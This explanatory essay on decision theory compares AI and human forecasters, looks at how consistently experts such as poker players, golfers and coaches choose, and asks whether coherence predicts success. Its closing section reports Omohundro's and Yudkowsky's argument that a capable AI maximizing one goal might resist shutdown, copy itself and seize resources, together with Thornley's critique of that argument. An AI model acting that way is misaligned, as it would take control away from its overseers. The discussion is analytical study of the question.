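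These links matter most for long-range risks, where nobody can check accuracy for decades. We can already tell that a forecaster is incoherent if they give a catastrophe a 3 percent chance by 2050 and a 2 percent chance by 2100. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in a tournament on threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on 38 questions that were settled by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate. That is mildly reassuring about superforecasters, since they were compared with specialists, but accuracy on three-year questions is weak evidence of anyone's judgment about 2100.

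### Human and AI forecasters in 2026

The best AI systems have roughly caught up with skilled human forecasters on accuracy. The main benchmark comparing them with superforecasters is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In July 2026 the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms, which often concern one-off events. Earlier that year, superforecasters still led the best models by 0.017 Brier points, a gap that the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* equated with about a year of progress.

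The institute collected the superforecasters' predictions for this comparison in 2024, and it has to adjust statistically because newer models answer different questions. *Not So Fast*, published by Good Judgment, which provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone in 2024 and updated little, so they lacked two of their main advantages. The company also suspects AI systems of copying the markets, since GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. These criticisms are fair, though Good Judgment has a commercial interest in making them.

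The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem of old human data by running new contests between its professional forecasters and AI bots. The table shows the average score per question for a team of the best bots against a team of ten professionals. A score of zero would mean a tie, and a negative score means the humans did better.

| Contest | Bot team's score |
| --- | --- |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
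| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Neither of the 2026 gaps was statistically significant. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. These professionals aren't necessarily superforecasters, and the questions resolve within months. Even so, the two lines of evidence agree fairly well. Neither contest measures coherence, and a program that answers each question separately could match human accuracy and still be open to a Dutch book.

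### Accurate beliefs and inconsistent choices

Expected utility theory requires both probabilities and utilities, but a forecasting tournament tests only the probabilities. Suppose a man correctly puts the chance of a flood this year at 2 percent. He buys flood insurance, cancels it, and later buys it back at a higher price, though neither the risk nor his circumstances have changed. No stable utility function for money fits his choices, but he gets the same Brier score as a neighbor who makes the same forecast and chooses consistently.

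The tournaments also gave every forecaster the same goal, a low score, so the results can't show whether the forecasters' own goals were consistent. Skill at estimating probabilities wouldn't prevent the Allais pattern either, because people violate independence even when the experimenter states all the odds.

Experience with uncertainty doesn't seem to guarantee consistent choices. Mellers, Stone and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by Valerie Reyna and others on *framing effects*, in which people choose differently depending on whether a problem presents the same risky options as gains or as losses. Intelligence analysts, whose job included assessing uncertain events, were more prone to this than college students were. The analysts weren't superforecasters, though, and superforecasters might do better.

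## Why do experts come closer in some tasks than in others?

Experts come closest to maximizing expected utility when similar decisions recur, one number measures success, and they can find out which decisions were mistakes. Skill gained this way often doesn't transfer to unfamiliar tasks, and even champions keep some habits that hurt their results in their own games. Some departures from maximization may be sensible when thinking takes time, but that can't explain all of them.

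### When experience produces good intuition

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had documented errors in intuitive judgment, while Gary Klein, who interviewed the fire commanders, was impressed by how well experts' intuition worked. They compared their views in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) and found that they mostly agreed. Both regarded skilled intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back something the expert has learned. For example, nurses in one intensive care unit for newborns could spot dangerous infections before blood tests detected them, but at first couldn't explain how. Researchers who questioned them about particular cases found a set of cues, a few of which were the opposite of the signs in adults.

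Kahneman and Klein set two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough to contain valid cues, and the person must have had a good opportunity to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Misleading feedback can be worse than none. They describe an early 20th-century physician who often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true.

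A regular environment can still involve a lot of luck. Kahneman and Klein count poker and warfare as regular, because the best moves reliably improve the chance of success. They say there are practically no valid cues for predicting the prices of individual stocks or long-range political events. For stocks this is slightly too strong, since the fund managers' purchases did beat randomly chosen stocks. The managers also illustrate Kahneman and Klein's point that professionals are often skilled at one part of a job and unskilled at a closely related part, and have trouble telling which is which. Feeling confident doesn't reliably show them where they are skilled, because a wrong intuition can feel just like a right one.

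| | Feedback | Repetition | Measurable objective | Tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poker professionals | Within minutes, but mixed with luck | Thousands of similar hands | Chips won | Solvers, for study between games |
| Traders | Seconds to years, with little on positions already sold | Frequent, but markets change | Money, though the firm's and the trader's interests can differ | Portfolio software, betting formulas, risk limits |
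| Military planners | Rare in war, with exercises as a substitute | Few real operations | None that covers a whole operation | Decision matrices, wargames, operations research |
| Superforecasters | Often within months, with an exact score | Hundreds of questions, many of them unusual | Brier score | Probability training, past frequencies, teammates |

Four professions are too few to show which column matters most, but poker suggests that fast feedback isn't enough. Suppose one way of playing a common situation earns one big blind more on average than another, and individual results have a standard deviation of 20 big blinds. A player would have to try each way about 3,200 times before the difference was twice its standard error. A solver can show the difference immediately because it estimates the value of each decision, so the player doesn't have to infer it from results.

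Formulas also treat the same case the same way every time. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1970 study in which 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality tests. The researcher fitted a formula to predict each clinician's judgments. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, presumably because they left out the clinicians' random variation. Across 136 comparisons of expert judgment with mechanical rules, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, the rules did better in about half and the experts in eight.

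These conditions explain accuracy better than they explain coherence. A person who makes the Allais choices gets no hint from the outcome that the two choices conflict, whether they win $5 million or nothing. Practice can therefore make someone very good at a task without making their preferences consistent.

### Do the skills transfer to a new game?

Soccer players have a reason to learn to be unpredictable, which is one part of equilibrium play. A penalty taker who shoots to the same side too often is easier for the goalkeeper to stop. Economists call the equilibrium strategy in games like this *minimax*.

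Experimenters often test equilibrium play with a four-card game. Each player holds a diamond, a spade, a heart and a club, and both show one card at the same time. The first player wins if both show diamonds, or if they show two different cards from the other three suits. Otherwise, the second player wins. In equilibrium, both show the diamond 40 percent of the time and each other card 20 percent, in an unpredictable order. Against an opponent who does this, the first player wins 40 percent of the time with a diamond. A heart also wins 40 percent of the time, because it beats a spade or a club, so neither card is better.

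Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008), in *Experientia docet*, had professional soccer players and college students play this game and a simpler one with the same structure as a penalty kick. The professionals played very close to equilibrium in both games, and the students did not. In the four-card game, the professionals showed the cards 39.8, 20.0, 19.8 and 20.4 percent of the time.

Levitt, List and Reiley (2009) could not reproduce this in *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field*. They recruited 130 players at the 2006 World Series of Poker, including 11 who had won a major title, as well as bridge professionals, students, and 32 people from three American professional soccer teams. In a two-card game, both sides should have played red 67 percent of the time. Students played it 61 percent of the time and the poker players 56 percent. In the four-card game, depending on the group, about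 20 to 45 percent of participants played cards at frequencies statistically incompatible with equilibrium, compared with 5 percent of the soccer players in the earlier experiment.

A player who expects the opponent to make mistakes has good reason to depart from equilibrium, so Levitt and colleagues had some of the poker players face a computer. They truthfully told 21 of them that the program would start with the theoretically correct strategy and exploit any departure from it. These players still departed from equilibrium, but they won 49.6 percent of rounds in the two-card game and 48.5 percent in the four-card game, compared with the 50 percent that equilibrium play would have won. At $1 a round for 150 rounds, their mistakes cost them less than $2.50 in either game.

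Another 13 players faced a computer that chose every card equally often, and their mistakes cost them much more. In the two-card game, they won only 50.9 percent of rounds when the best reply would have won 75 percent, a loss of about $36 each. Nobody had told them how this computer played, so they had to notice the pattern themselves. They did better in the four-card game, winning 57.5 percent of rounds when the best reply would have won 62.5 percent. Finding and exploiting weaknesses is supposed to be one of a poker professional's main skills, but these players managed it only partially in an unfamiliar game.

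The soccer players apparently didn't see the connection with penalties. Levitt and colleagues asked 12 of them whether the card game reminded them of any other game, and none mentioned penalty kicks. When asked directly about penalties, five of the other 20 said the two were comparable and nine said they were somewhat comparable. Many had probably never needed the skill, since few professionals take penalties in matches, and 44 percent said they would always shoot the same way.

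The American players also played fewer rounds, in their locker rooms and against teammates, and Levitt and colleagues don't know whether these differences mattered. Wooders (2010), in *Does Experience Teach?*, reanalyzed the original data and found that the professionals' play was inconsistent with equilibrium in several ways. Players who used a card too often in the first half of the experiment tended to use it too rarely in the second. Frequencies also varied too little across players. According to Levitt and colleagues, none of the professionals in the penalty game was more than five percentage points from the equilibrium frequency, but someone who chose at random for 200 rounds would miss by more than that about one time in seven.

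The professionals may have been keeping track of their totals and correcting them, which produces the right percentages but makes the next card easier to predict. The students' choices were closer to equilibrium on each of Wooders's measures. The evidence that game-playing skill transfers to abstract tasks is therefore weak. Van Essen and Wooders found some evidence of transfer among experienced poker players, but their four-card game kept poker's vocabulary and betting.

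### Does trading teach people to trade?

Experienced people may behave differently because they learned from experience or because those with less talent quit. The economist John List tried to separate these explanations at sports-card shows, where both professional dealers and ordinary collectors trade. He studied the *endowment effect*, the tendency to value something more because one owns it, which economists often attribute to loss aversion.

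In *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (2003), List gave each participant one of two pieces of sports memorabilia at random, then offered to swap it for the other. If ownership makes no difference, about half of the participants should accept, because each had an even chance of receiving the item they liked less. About 45 percent of the dealers swapped, compared with about 23 percent of the other participants. Collectors who were frequent traders behaved much like the dealers.

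List tested some of the collectors again months later, and those who had traded more in the meantime had become more willing to swap. But people who were losing their reluctance may have chosen to trade more. In a 2011 follow-up, List randomly encouraged some people to trade, and the experience reduced their endowment effect. So people do seem to learn from trading, though selection may add to the difference between dealers and novices. What they learned also carried over to other goods. In a 2004 experiment with mugs and chocolate bars, experienced card traders again showed little or no endowment effect.

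Market experience may get people used to trading without making them less averse to losses in general. In *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the “Endowment Effect”*, Engelmann and Hollard (2010) distinguish uncertainty about which item one prefers from uncertainty about trading itself, such as the worry that a stranger's offer must have a catch. They suspected that uncertainty about trading was the main cause of the endowment effect. When they made people trade away what they owned in a series of exchanges, the effect disappeared in a later test. The Chicago traders would fit this explanation, since they exchanged contracts all day but still bet much less when they saw the result of every round.

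Market experience doesn't remove every inconsistency. In another of List's experiments, dealers who valued a set of ten good cards offered more, on average, than dealers who valued the same ten cards plus three poor ones. They probably wouldn't have done so if they had seen both sets together, so the error resembles the one that Chicago traders made when they saw only one of the two Allais choices.

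### Putts and fourth downs

Golf is a good test of whether mastery and high stakes remove biases such as loss aversion. A tournament golfer's result depends on total strokes, but every hole also has a *par*, the number of strokes a good player should need. A missed putt adds one stroke to the total whether it was for par or for birdie (one stroke under par). To a loss-averse golfer, though, a missed par putt feels like a loss, while a missed birdie putt feels like a gain that didn't happen.

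In *Is Tiger Woods Loss Averse?* (2011), the economist Devin Pope and the psychologist Maurice Schweitzer analyzed more than 2.5 million putts by PGA Tour professionals. Golfers made birdie putts about two percentage points less often than comparable par putts. Woods, then the best player in the world, showed the same tendency. The difference adds about one stroke to a golfer's score over a four-day tournament, which can cost a lot of prize money.

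Golfers putting for par have often played the hole differently from those putting for birdie, so the comparison isn't an experiment. Par putters may, for example, have learned the slope of the green from an earlier putt. Pope and Schweitzer found that the gap remained when they accounted for distance, earlier putts and position on the green. Golfers also tended to hit birdie putts more softly, as if guarding against a bad miss. This caution can be sensible, but if so, it should be equally sensible for a par putt from the same spot.

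In American football, coaches made a larger and more obvious mistake. A team has four attempts, called downs, to advance the ball ten yards. On the fourth, it can either kick or "go for it" by trying to gain the remaining yards. If that fails, the opponent takes over where the ball is. The economist David Romer estimated the value of these choices in *Do Firms Maximize?* (2006). He used only first-quarter plays because maximizing expected points early in a game comes close to maximizing the chance of winning.

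A football team on fourth down, two yards from the opponent's goal line, can kick for an almost certain three points or go for a touchdown. Going for it has about a 3/7 chance of success, and a touchdown is worth about seven points with the extra kick that follows, so the average is also three. But if the attempt fails, the opponent starts from its own two-yard line, a much worse position than it would usually have after a successful kick, so going for it is better. To measure such differences, Romer calculated the value of having the ball at each point on the field, counting the scores likely to follow for either side.

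On roughly 1,100 fourth downs where David Romer's estimates favored going for it, NFL teams kicked about nine times in ten. He calculated that better choices would have won a typical team about one extra game every three seasons. Coaches may have been maximizing something other than wins, such as their chance of keeping their jobs, since fans and owners blame a coach more for a failed gamble than for a routine kick. In that case, their choices would be consistent but would still reduce the team's chance of winning.

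Football play-calling had similar problems. If a defense is responding correctly, running and passing should be about equally productive on average, because otherwise the offense should use the better one more. *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax* (Kovash and Levitt, 2009) examined 125,000 football plays and found that teams passed too little and switched too predictably between running and passing. In the paper's sample of more than three million baseball pitches, pitchers apparently threw too many fastballs. By a rough calculation, correcting these errors could be worth more than half a win per season to a football team and up to two wins to a baseball team.

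Coaches have since gone for it more often on fourth down, with attempts rising from about 500 in the 2017 season to about 800 in 2021, when teams played one extra game each. Teams hired analysts, who supply charts or live estimates of how each option affects the chance of winning, and reporters and fans can now check decisions against similar models. Virgil Carter, a professional quarterback, and the operations researcher Robert Machol had published the basic analysis in 1978, in *Optimal Strategy on Fourth Down*. Coaches had decades of experience and plenty of incentive, but most changed only when the calculation became a normal part of the job.

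The benchmark is less exact than the charts suggest. In *Analytics, have some humility*, the statisticians Ryan Brill, Ronald Yurko and Abraham Wyner argue that the models are based on too few games to settle many close decisions. This uncertainty makes it hard to fault a coach for any one kick, but random errors in judging close calls wouldn't explain why coaches consistently leaned toward kicking.

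### When a shortcut is the best policy

The standards used so far treat thinking as free. *Resource-rational analysis*, which the cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in a 2020 paper of that name, includes its cost. It judges a way of deciding by

expected utility of the resulting choice − cost of the time and effort spent

and asks which method scores highest among those that a person's mind can carry out. The best method is often a shortcut that sometimes gives the wrong answer.

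Suppose a planner compares two plans by repeatedly imagining how each would turn out. The better plan comes out ahead in 80 percent of these rounds, and the planner chooses whichever plan wins the most rounds. The planner gains 100 points for choosing the better plan and loses 4 points for the time each round takes.

| Rounds | Chance of choosing the better plan | Average value after costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
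| 1 | 80.0% | 76.0 |
| 3 | 89.6% | 77.6 |
| 5 | 94.2% | 74.2 |

The planner should stop after three rounds, although it will then choose the worse plan about one time in ten. If each round subtracted 6 points, one round would be enough. If the better plan were worth 1,000 points and each round still subtracted 4, the planner should continue for nine rounds. A naval captain who acts on the first workable option may also be accepting some risk of a worse plan in order to deliberate less, which the recognition-primed decision model allows.

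Critics object that a theorist can use this reasoning to excuse any error after the fact, by supposing that the better choice would have taken too much effort. Lieder and Griffiths' procedure allows this, because researchers can revise their assumptions about mental limits when people don't behave as predicted. The reasoning also faces a regress, since working out which shortcut is best may take more thought than solving the original problem. Defenders reply that evolution and practice could have supplied good shortcuts without people having to work them out, but they still need evidence that this happened.

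Researchers can test the theory by predicting how people's judgments will change when slowness or errors are penalized more. *Anchoring* is the tendency for an estimate to stay close to a number that someone has just seen. Kahneman and Klein describe asking some people whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, and others whether it costs more or less than $30,000. The two groups' own estimates could then differ by as much as $35,000. On the resource-rational account, people start at the anchor and adjust step by step until another step isn't worth the time. Anchoring should therefore get stronger when slowness is penalized more and weaker when errors are penalized more. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues found both effects in experiments that charged people for time and for errors. Kahneman and Klein instead attribute anchoring to the expensive or cheap cars that the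 question automatically brings to mind, and on that account extra effort should reduce it less.

Another approach is to make each step of thought visible and charge people for it. In *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning* (2022), Frederick Callaway and colleagues had people plan routes on a screen where they had to click to see what each location was worth. This let the researchers calculate the best planning method for the task. People adapted their planning to the situation much as the calculation predicted, but they also departed from it systematically. The researchers suggest that other mental limits, not yet identified, may be responsible. This may be true, but critics object to this kind of explanation until someone specifies the limits and tests them separately.

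A simpler check is whether an equally easy method would have worked better. The fund managers' selling shortcut fails this check, because picking a stock at random takes less thought and would have earned them more. Betting on tails with a coin that favors heads also fails, since betting on heads is just as easy. Fourth downs are less clear. A coach in 1998 couldn't have done Romer's calculation on the sideline, but a team could have paid someone to do it once and print the answers on a card.

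## Does greater consistency make people more successful?

People whose choices are more consistent tend to be wealthier, and forecasters whose probabilities are more coherent are often more accurate, but there is little evidence that consistency causes their success. According to expected utility theory, incoherent agents expose themselves to guaranteed losses, but psychologists who searched the literature found almost no one who had suffered such losses. In one large experiment, the inconsistent participants did better than the consistent ones.

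### The search for money pumps

In a *preference reversal*, a person chooses one of two bets but puts a higher price on the other. In a well-known example, the first bet wins $4 with a chance of 35 in 36 and otherwise loses $1. The second wins $16 with a chance of 11 in 36 and otherwise loses $1.50. Both are worth about $3.85 on average. Many people choose the first bet but price the second higher. Suppose a woman who prefers the first bet prices it at $3 and the second at $5, and will trade at those prices. A dealer could sell her the second bet for $5, swap it for the first, and buy that back for $3. She would then have no bet and be $2 poorer.

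Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, looked for evidence that people really lose money in such ways. They searched a large database of academic publications for several kinds of incoherence:

| Kind of incoherence | Publications found | Evidence of costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intransitive choices (money pumps and Dutch books) | 107 | No example of a person who kept losing money |
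| Preference reversals | 1,036 | Four experiments that tested for costs |
| Preferences that reverse when a third option appears | 200 | None |

Arkes and colleagues also checked hundreds of publications on framing effects. Only a few negotiation experiments came close to measuring whether these effects left people worse off, and some of those used course grades. In 2011 the team asked roughly 1,000 researchers for examples of incoherence making people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. The researchers suggested ten studies, and the team thought only one deserved a closer look. In that study, people's bets violated the rule that two events together can't be more likely than either one alone, but the money was hypothetical.

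In three of the four experiments on preference reversals, people mostly stopped making the error once someone exploited it. In one, reversals fell from a third of choices to fewer than 5 percent after nine rounds of exploitation. In another, reversals in one group fell from 55 to 1 after three trades. In the fourth, reversals were uncommon from the start and did not become rarer, but their average cost fell by 39 percent.

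Arkes and colleagues conclude that coherence is a poor general measure of good judgment, though they acknowledge that a lack of evidence of harm doesn't show that incoherence is harmless. Most of the researchers whose work they reviewed never tried to measure harm. Incoherence can also be harmful without anyone exploiting it. The two army staffs that valued equally important bridges differently lost a chance to improve their odds without extra casualties. Researchers looking for money pumps would miss losses like this, and the staffs themselves might never notice them.

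### When inconsistency makes sense

Arkes and colleagues also argue that sensible behavior can break a consistency rule. One of their examples is a model of an animal that must avoid both starvation and predators in winter. It uses one unit of energy per period and can feed in three places:

- *A* gives two units of energy half the time and has no predators.
- *B* gives two units 55 percent of the time, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of death.
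- *C* gives two units 75 percent of the time, with the same chance of death as B.

For a wide range of energy reserves, the animal survives best by choosing B over A, C over B, and A over C, which violates transitivity. These choices make sense if it will face the same pair of places again and again. When choosing between A and C, the animal can stay safely at A for now because it can refill quickly at C if its reserves run low. It can't wait at A when the alternative is B, because B refills its reserves too slowly.

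A defender of transitivity can reply that "A, with C available later" is a different outcome from "A, with B available later". Described this way, the choices are consistent and maximize the animal's chance of survival. The example therefore shows that an observer can mistake a good policy for an incoherent one, but it doesn't show that incoherence helped the animal. The same reply applies to a polite dinner guest who takes an apple from a bowl of two but leaves the last one.

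Their point about computation is harder to answer. A person with 3,000 beliefs would have 4,498,500 pairs to check for contradictions. At one second per pair, this would take about 156 eight-hour days (Arkes and colleagues say more than six years, which seems to be an arithmetic error). Checking pairs would also miss some contradictions, because three beliefs can conflict even when any two are compatible. For large networks of linked probabilities, no known fast method always works. So even someone who wants to be coherent has to choose which inconsistencies to look for.

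### Professionals make these errors at work

Defenders of coherence can reply that professionals make the same errors at work, where they may have serious consequences for other people. In one study, 27 judges, law professors and other professional jurists considered two realistic rape cases in which DNA was the main evidence. They saw the statistics either as conditional probabilities, such as the chance that an innocent person's DNA would match, or as counts of people.

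Suppose one person in 100,000 would match by chance. In a city of a million people, about ten people besides the source would match, so without further evidence the chance that a man who matches is the source is only about 1 in 11. When the jurists were given counts instead of conditional probabilities, the share who correctly estimated the chance that the defendant was the source rose from 13 to 68 percent, and the share who would have convicted him fell from 45 to 32 percent.

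The study used case files rather than real trials, but its result weakens the argument that people will learn to avoid harmful inconsistencies. A judge who convicts because of the wording may never notice the inconsistency, unlike someone who loses money to a dealer exploiting their preference reversal. Arkes and colleagues object to coherence as a universal standard but accept it where it serves some further goal. They cite this study as a case where consistency matters, because courts should treat defendants equally. In *The rationality wars*, Gigerenzer (2024) writes that psychologists of the 1970s turned these axioms into a universal norm for individuals.

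### More consistent households are wealthier

The best evidence that consistency is associated with success outside the laboratory comes from the Netherlands. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) gave 1,182 adults from a long-running household survey 25 budgets to divide between two accounts, only one of which would pay, with equal probability. Participants averaged 0.88 out of 1 on the consistency index (CCEI). People with more education and higher incomes scored higher, and those aged 65 or older scored about 0.05 lower than those under 35.

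The researchers compared these scores with household wealth, excluding pensions. The main analysis covered 517 households and used the score of whoever managed the household's finances. Among households with similar incomes, education, occupations, ages and family structures, those where this person scored one standard deviation higher had about 18 percent more wealth. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from roughly 3 to 33 percent.

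The link barely changed when Choi and colleagues also accounted for earlier income, attitudes to risk, conscientiousness or expected lifespan. It shrank by about 13 percent when they added scores on the cognitive reflection test, the trick questions on which traders did well. The test has only three questions, and many participants hadn't taken it, so a fuller measure of intelligence might explain more of the link. Wealth could also make people more consistent, for example if money worries make it harder to concentrate.

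The index tests only whether choices fit some utility function, so the result is weak evidence about expected utility itself. Someone who puts every point in the same account scores a perfect 1, even though that account is often the more expensive of two equally good chances. Choi and colleagues calculated a stricter score that penalizes such choices, but it didn't help predict wealth once they accounted for the basic score. A measure of how often people seemed to choose at random in a separate experiment did appear to help. That suggests care or attention may matter more than closeness to expected utility maximization.

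More consistent people may be wealthier partly because they are more likely to own a home. People who scored one standard deviation higher for consistency were about five percentage points more likely to be homeowners, and Dutch tax law strongly favored owners with mortgages. However, this is also a correlation, and people with savings find it easier to buy a home.

### Inconsistent people who earned more

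*Inconsistency Pays?* (Berg, Eckel and Johnson, 2010) found nearly the opposite among 881 people in Canada. Each person made 40 choices between a smaller payment sooner and a larger one later, and 32 choices involving risk. People are inconsistent over time if, for example, they choose $65 today over $78 in one year, but would choose $78 in two years over $65 in one year. By this standard, 758 participants were inconsistent at least once.

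The researchers added up the value of each person's 72 choices, discounting later payments at 5 percent a year and counting gambles at their expected value. The average total was $4,574. People who were inconsistent over time scored $213 more than those who weren't, and people classified as violating expected utility scored $112 more than the rest. Adjusting for risk-taking, income and other characteristics reduced these differences to $197 and $47.

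This scoring method explains much of the first result. Every later payment offered a return of at least 5 percent a year, so waiting always scored at least as well as taking the money now. A person who always waited would have been perfectly consistent and earned the top score on these 40 choices. But many consistent people were impatient. In one comparison, 302 people gave the same answers whether the first payment was due now or in a year. Of these, 109 never waited and only 69 always did. Inconsistent people scored higher because they waited some of the time. A very impatient person also isn't making a mistake by their own standards, particularly if they need the money to repay a high-interest debt.

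The second result has a different problem, because many of the people classified as violating expected utility may not have violated it. Most of them had switched between caution and boldness on choices like these:

- $60 for certain, or an even chance of $120 or nothing.
- $60 for certain, or an even chance of $80 or $40.

The most common switch was to take the certain $60 in the first choice and gamble in the second. A utility function can fit this pattern only if it is risk-averse over some amounts and risk-seeking over others. Suppose $0, $40, $60, $80 and $120 have utilities of 0, 5, 5.5, 7 and 8. The certain $60 then has a utility of 5.5, which is more than the first gamble's 4 but less than the second gamble's 6. This function is unusual, but it is consistent with expected utility theory.

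Berg and colleagues also found that people who were inconsistent over time scored about $14 more on the risky choices, which their greater patience can't directly explain. Still, the study mainly shows that consistent preferences can earn little money. Lambrecht similarly found that poker players who tended to quit when ahead did not earn significantly less than unclassified players of similar skill and activity.

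### Do coherent people have more accurate beliefs?

Studies from the 1980s and 1990s found no reliable link between the coherence and the accuracy of people's probability judgments. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) asked 125 academics, nearly all economists, about a screening test for prostate cancer. They checked each person's estimates for consistency with Bayes' rule and for accuracy against medical evidence. The correlation between consistency and accuracy was zero, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs.

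*The Wisdom of the Coherent* (Collins, Mandel and colleagues, 2023) argues that the early studies were too small to detect a moderate link. Those studies also measured coherence in a way that let opposite errors cancel out. If someone's probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 110 percent, and those for another such pair add up to 90 percent, the average error is zero even though both pairs are incoherent. Some later studies found correlations, and superforecasters' better scores on Bayes' rule problems also suggest a link.

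Coherence can also help when combining many people's judgments. Suppose a man gives a 70 percent chance that Neil Armstrong was the first person on the moon, a 20 percent chance that it was Buzz Aldrin, and a 60 percent chance that it was one of the two. The third figure should equal the sum of the first two. The nearest coherent set of answers is 60, 10 and 70 percent. This correction reduces the sum of his squared errors by 0.03, whether the truth is Armstrong, Aldrin or someone else.

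The size of the correction can also determine how much his answers count. Here the distance between the two sets of answers is √(0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.17. One of the formulas that Collins and colleagues tested gives each person a weight of

e^(−10 × distance)

so this man's answers would count about 18 percent as much as those of someone who was fully coherent. Earlier researchers had used similar weights to improve group forecasts of sports, economic figures and US presidential elections.

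Collins and colleagues tested the method on data from two earlier projects. In one, 58 students judged statements about 60 factual topics. In the other, 2,858 people estimated probabilities about turtles on an imaginary island, using statistics that the researchers supplied. Compared with giving everyone equal weight, weighting by coherence reduced the group's average error by up to 21 percent for the factual questions and up to 38 percent for the turtles. Both the weighted and equal-weight averages used corrected answers, so these gains came from identifying better judges. They are the best results from many combinations of formula and group size, so a forecaster who had to choose a formula in advance should expect smaller gains.

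Four participants in the turtle experiments answered 50 percent to every question, which was perfectly coherent but inaccurate. In large groups, the harshest weighting formulas gave such people too much influence.

### Why the two might go together

If consistency causes success, making someone more consistent should improve their results. It does in the moon example, where the correction slightly reduces the man's error without adding any knowledge. The preference-reversal experiments also show that an inconsistency can cost money when a dealer exploits it. Neither result shows that more consistent choices would make a family richer. The Dutch study can't show this either, because the researchers observed people's consistency without changing it.

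Alternatively, a third factor, such as intelligence, attention or knowledge, may produce both consistency and success. Results for the factual questions support this explanation for knowledge. Weighting worked better when related statements were at least 60 questions apart than when they were together. People who know that Armstrong was first will give matching answers even if they have forgotten what they said earlier, whereas people who are guessing probably won't. Weights based on a person's coherence on other topics helped only slightly when related statements were far apart, and hardly at all when they were together. They should have helped more if coherence on the factual questions mainly reflected general intelligence.

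In some tasks, accuracy requires little more than coherence. The turtle problems supplied all the necessary numbers, and the correct answers followed from Bayes' rule, so anyone who applied the rule properly was both coherent and accurate. Coherence on one set of estimates therefore helped predict accuracy on another. This finding is less informative about problems where people have to find the facts themselves, as the economists' beliefs about cancer screening illustrate.

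Researchers could test whether consistency makes people wealthier by teaching it to a randomly chosen group and following their finances for several years. The closest experiment described so far is the Good Judgment Project's training in probabilistic reasoning, which made forecasts more accurate. But the training taught several skills at once, including the use of past frequencies, so the result doesn't show that coherence alone improved accuracy.

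## Does high performance require an AI to be a consistent maximizer?

An AI can outperform every human at a task without maximizing a single utility function across everything it does. But some researchers have argued that very capable AI systems will behave like expected utility maximizers, because inconsistent agents lose things they value and capable agents avoid such losses. If they are right, such systems could be dangerous, since a machine that pursued one goal everywhere might seize resources and resist shutdown. Critics have found serious gaps in the argument. A weaker version still holds, which is that inconsistency often leads to losses, so designers, rivals and the systems themselves have some reason to reduce it.

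### The argument from sure losses

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, imagined a robot built only to play chess. A robot that is switched off wins no more games, so he expected a powerful enough version to resist shutdown, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. He thought that almost any sufficiently powerful AI would come to maximize the expected value of a utility function. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, made a related case in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), sets out the reasoning roughly as follows:

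1. An agent whose choices fit no utility function is liable to accept sure losses, ending up with less of something it values and no more of anything else.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not accept sure losses.
3. So sufficiently advanced AI systems will choose as if they were maximizing expected utility.

Yudkowsky illustrates the first step with a version of the Allais choices. A man prefers a certain $1 million to a 90 percent chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45 percent chance of $5 million to a 50 percent chance of $1 million. In one minute, a coin flip will decide whether he gets to play. If he does, he gets the certain $1 million when a switch is set to A, or the 90 percent chance of $5 million when it is set to B.

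The switch starts at A. Before the coin flip, A gives him a 50 percent chance of $1 million and B gives him a 45 percent chance of $5 million, so he pays a penny to move the switch to B. After the coin lands in his favor, A guarantees him $1 million, so he pays another penny to move the switch back to A, for a total of two cents with no change in the switch's position.

Yudkowsky describes a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget, but spends $1 million on a transplant that saves one person and refuses $10,000 for hygiene training that would save 100. Like the two army staffs that valued equally important bridges differently, the administrator loses out even though nobody exploits the inconsistency. Once moving money between options could not save more lives, the administrator's spending fits a consistent price per life, apart from complications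 with very large items.

Omohundro gave a reason to think machines would remove more of these weaknesses than people do. Markets and natural selection create pressure to fix only the weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting. An AI that could rewrite itself would look for every weakness and remove those that didn't take too many resources to fix. Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but adds that people probably couldn't spot the remaining errors of a machine much more intelligent than they are, so it would still look like a maximizer to us.

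### What the theorems prove

Thornley objects that none of the theorems cited for the first step proves it:

| Theorem | What it establishes | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern's, and Savage's | Preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy certain axioms | Any mention of losses |
| Dutch book theorems | Incoherent probabilities expose an agent to sure losses | Any restriction on preferences |
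| Complete class theorem | A policy that no other policy beats outright must maximize expected utility for some set of probabilities | An argument for completeness and transitivity, which it assumes |

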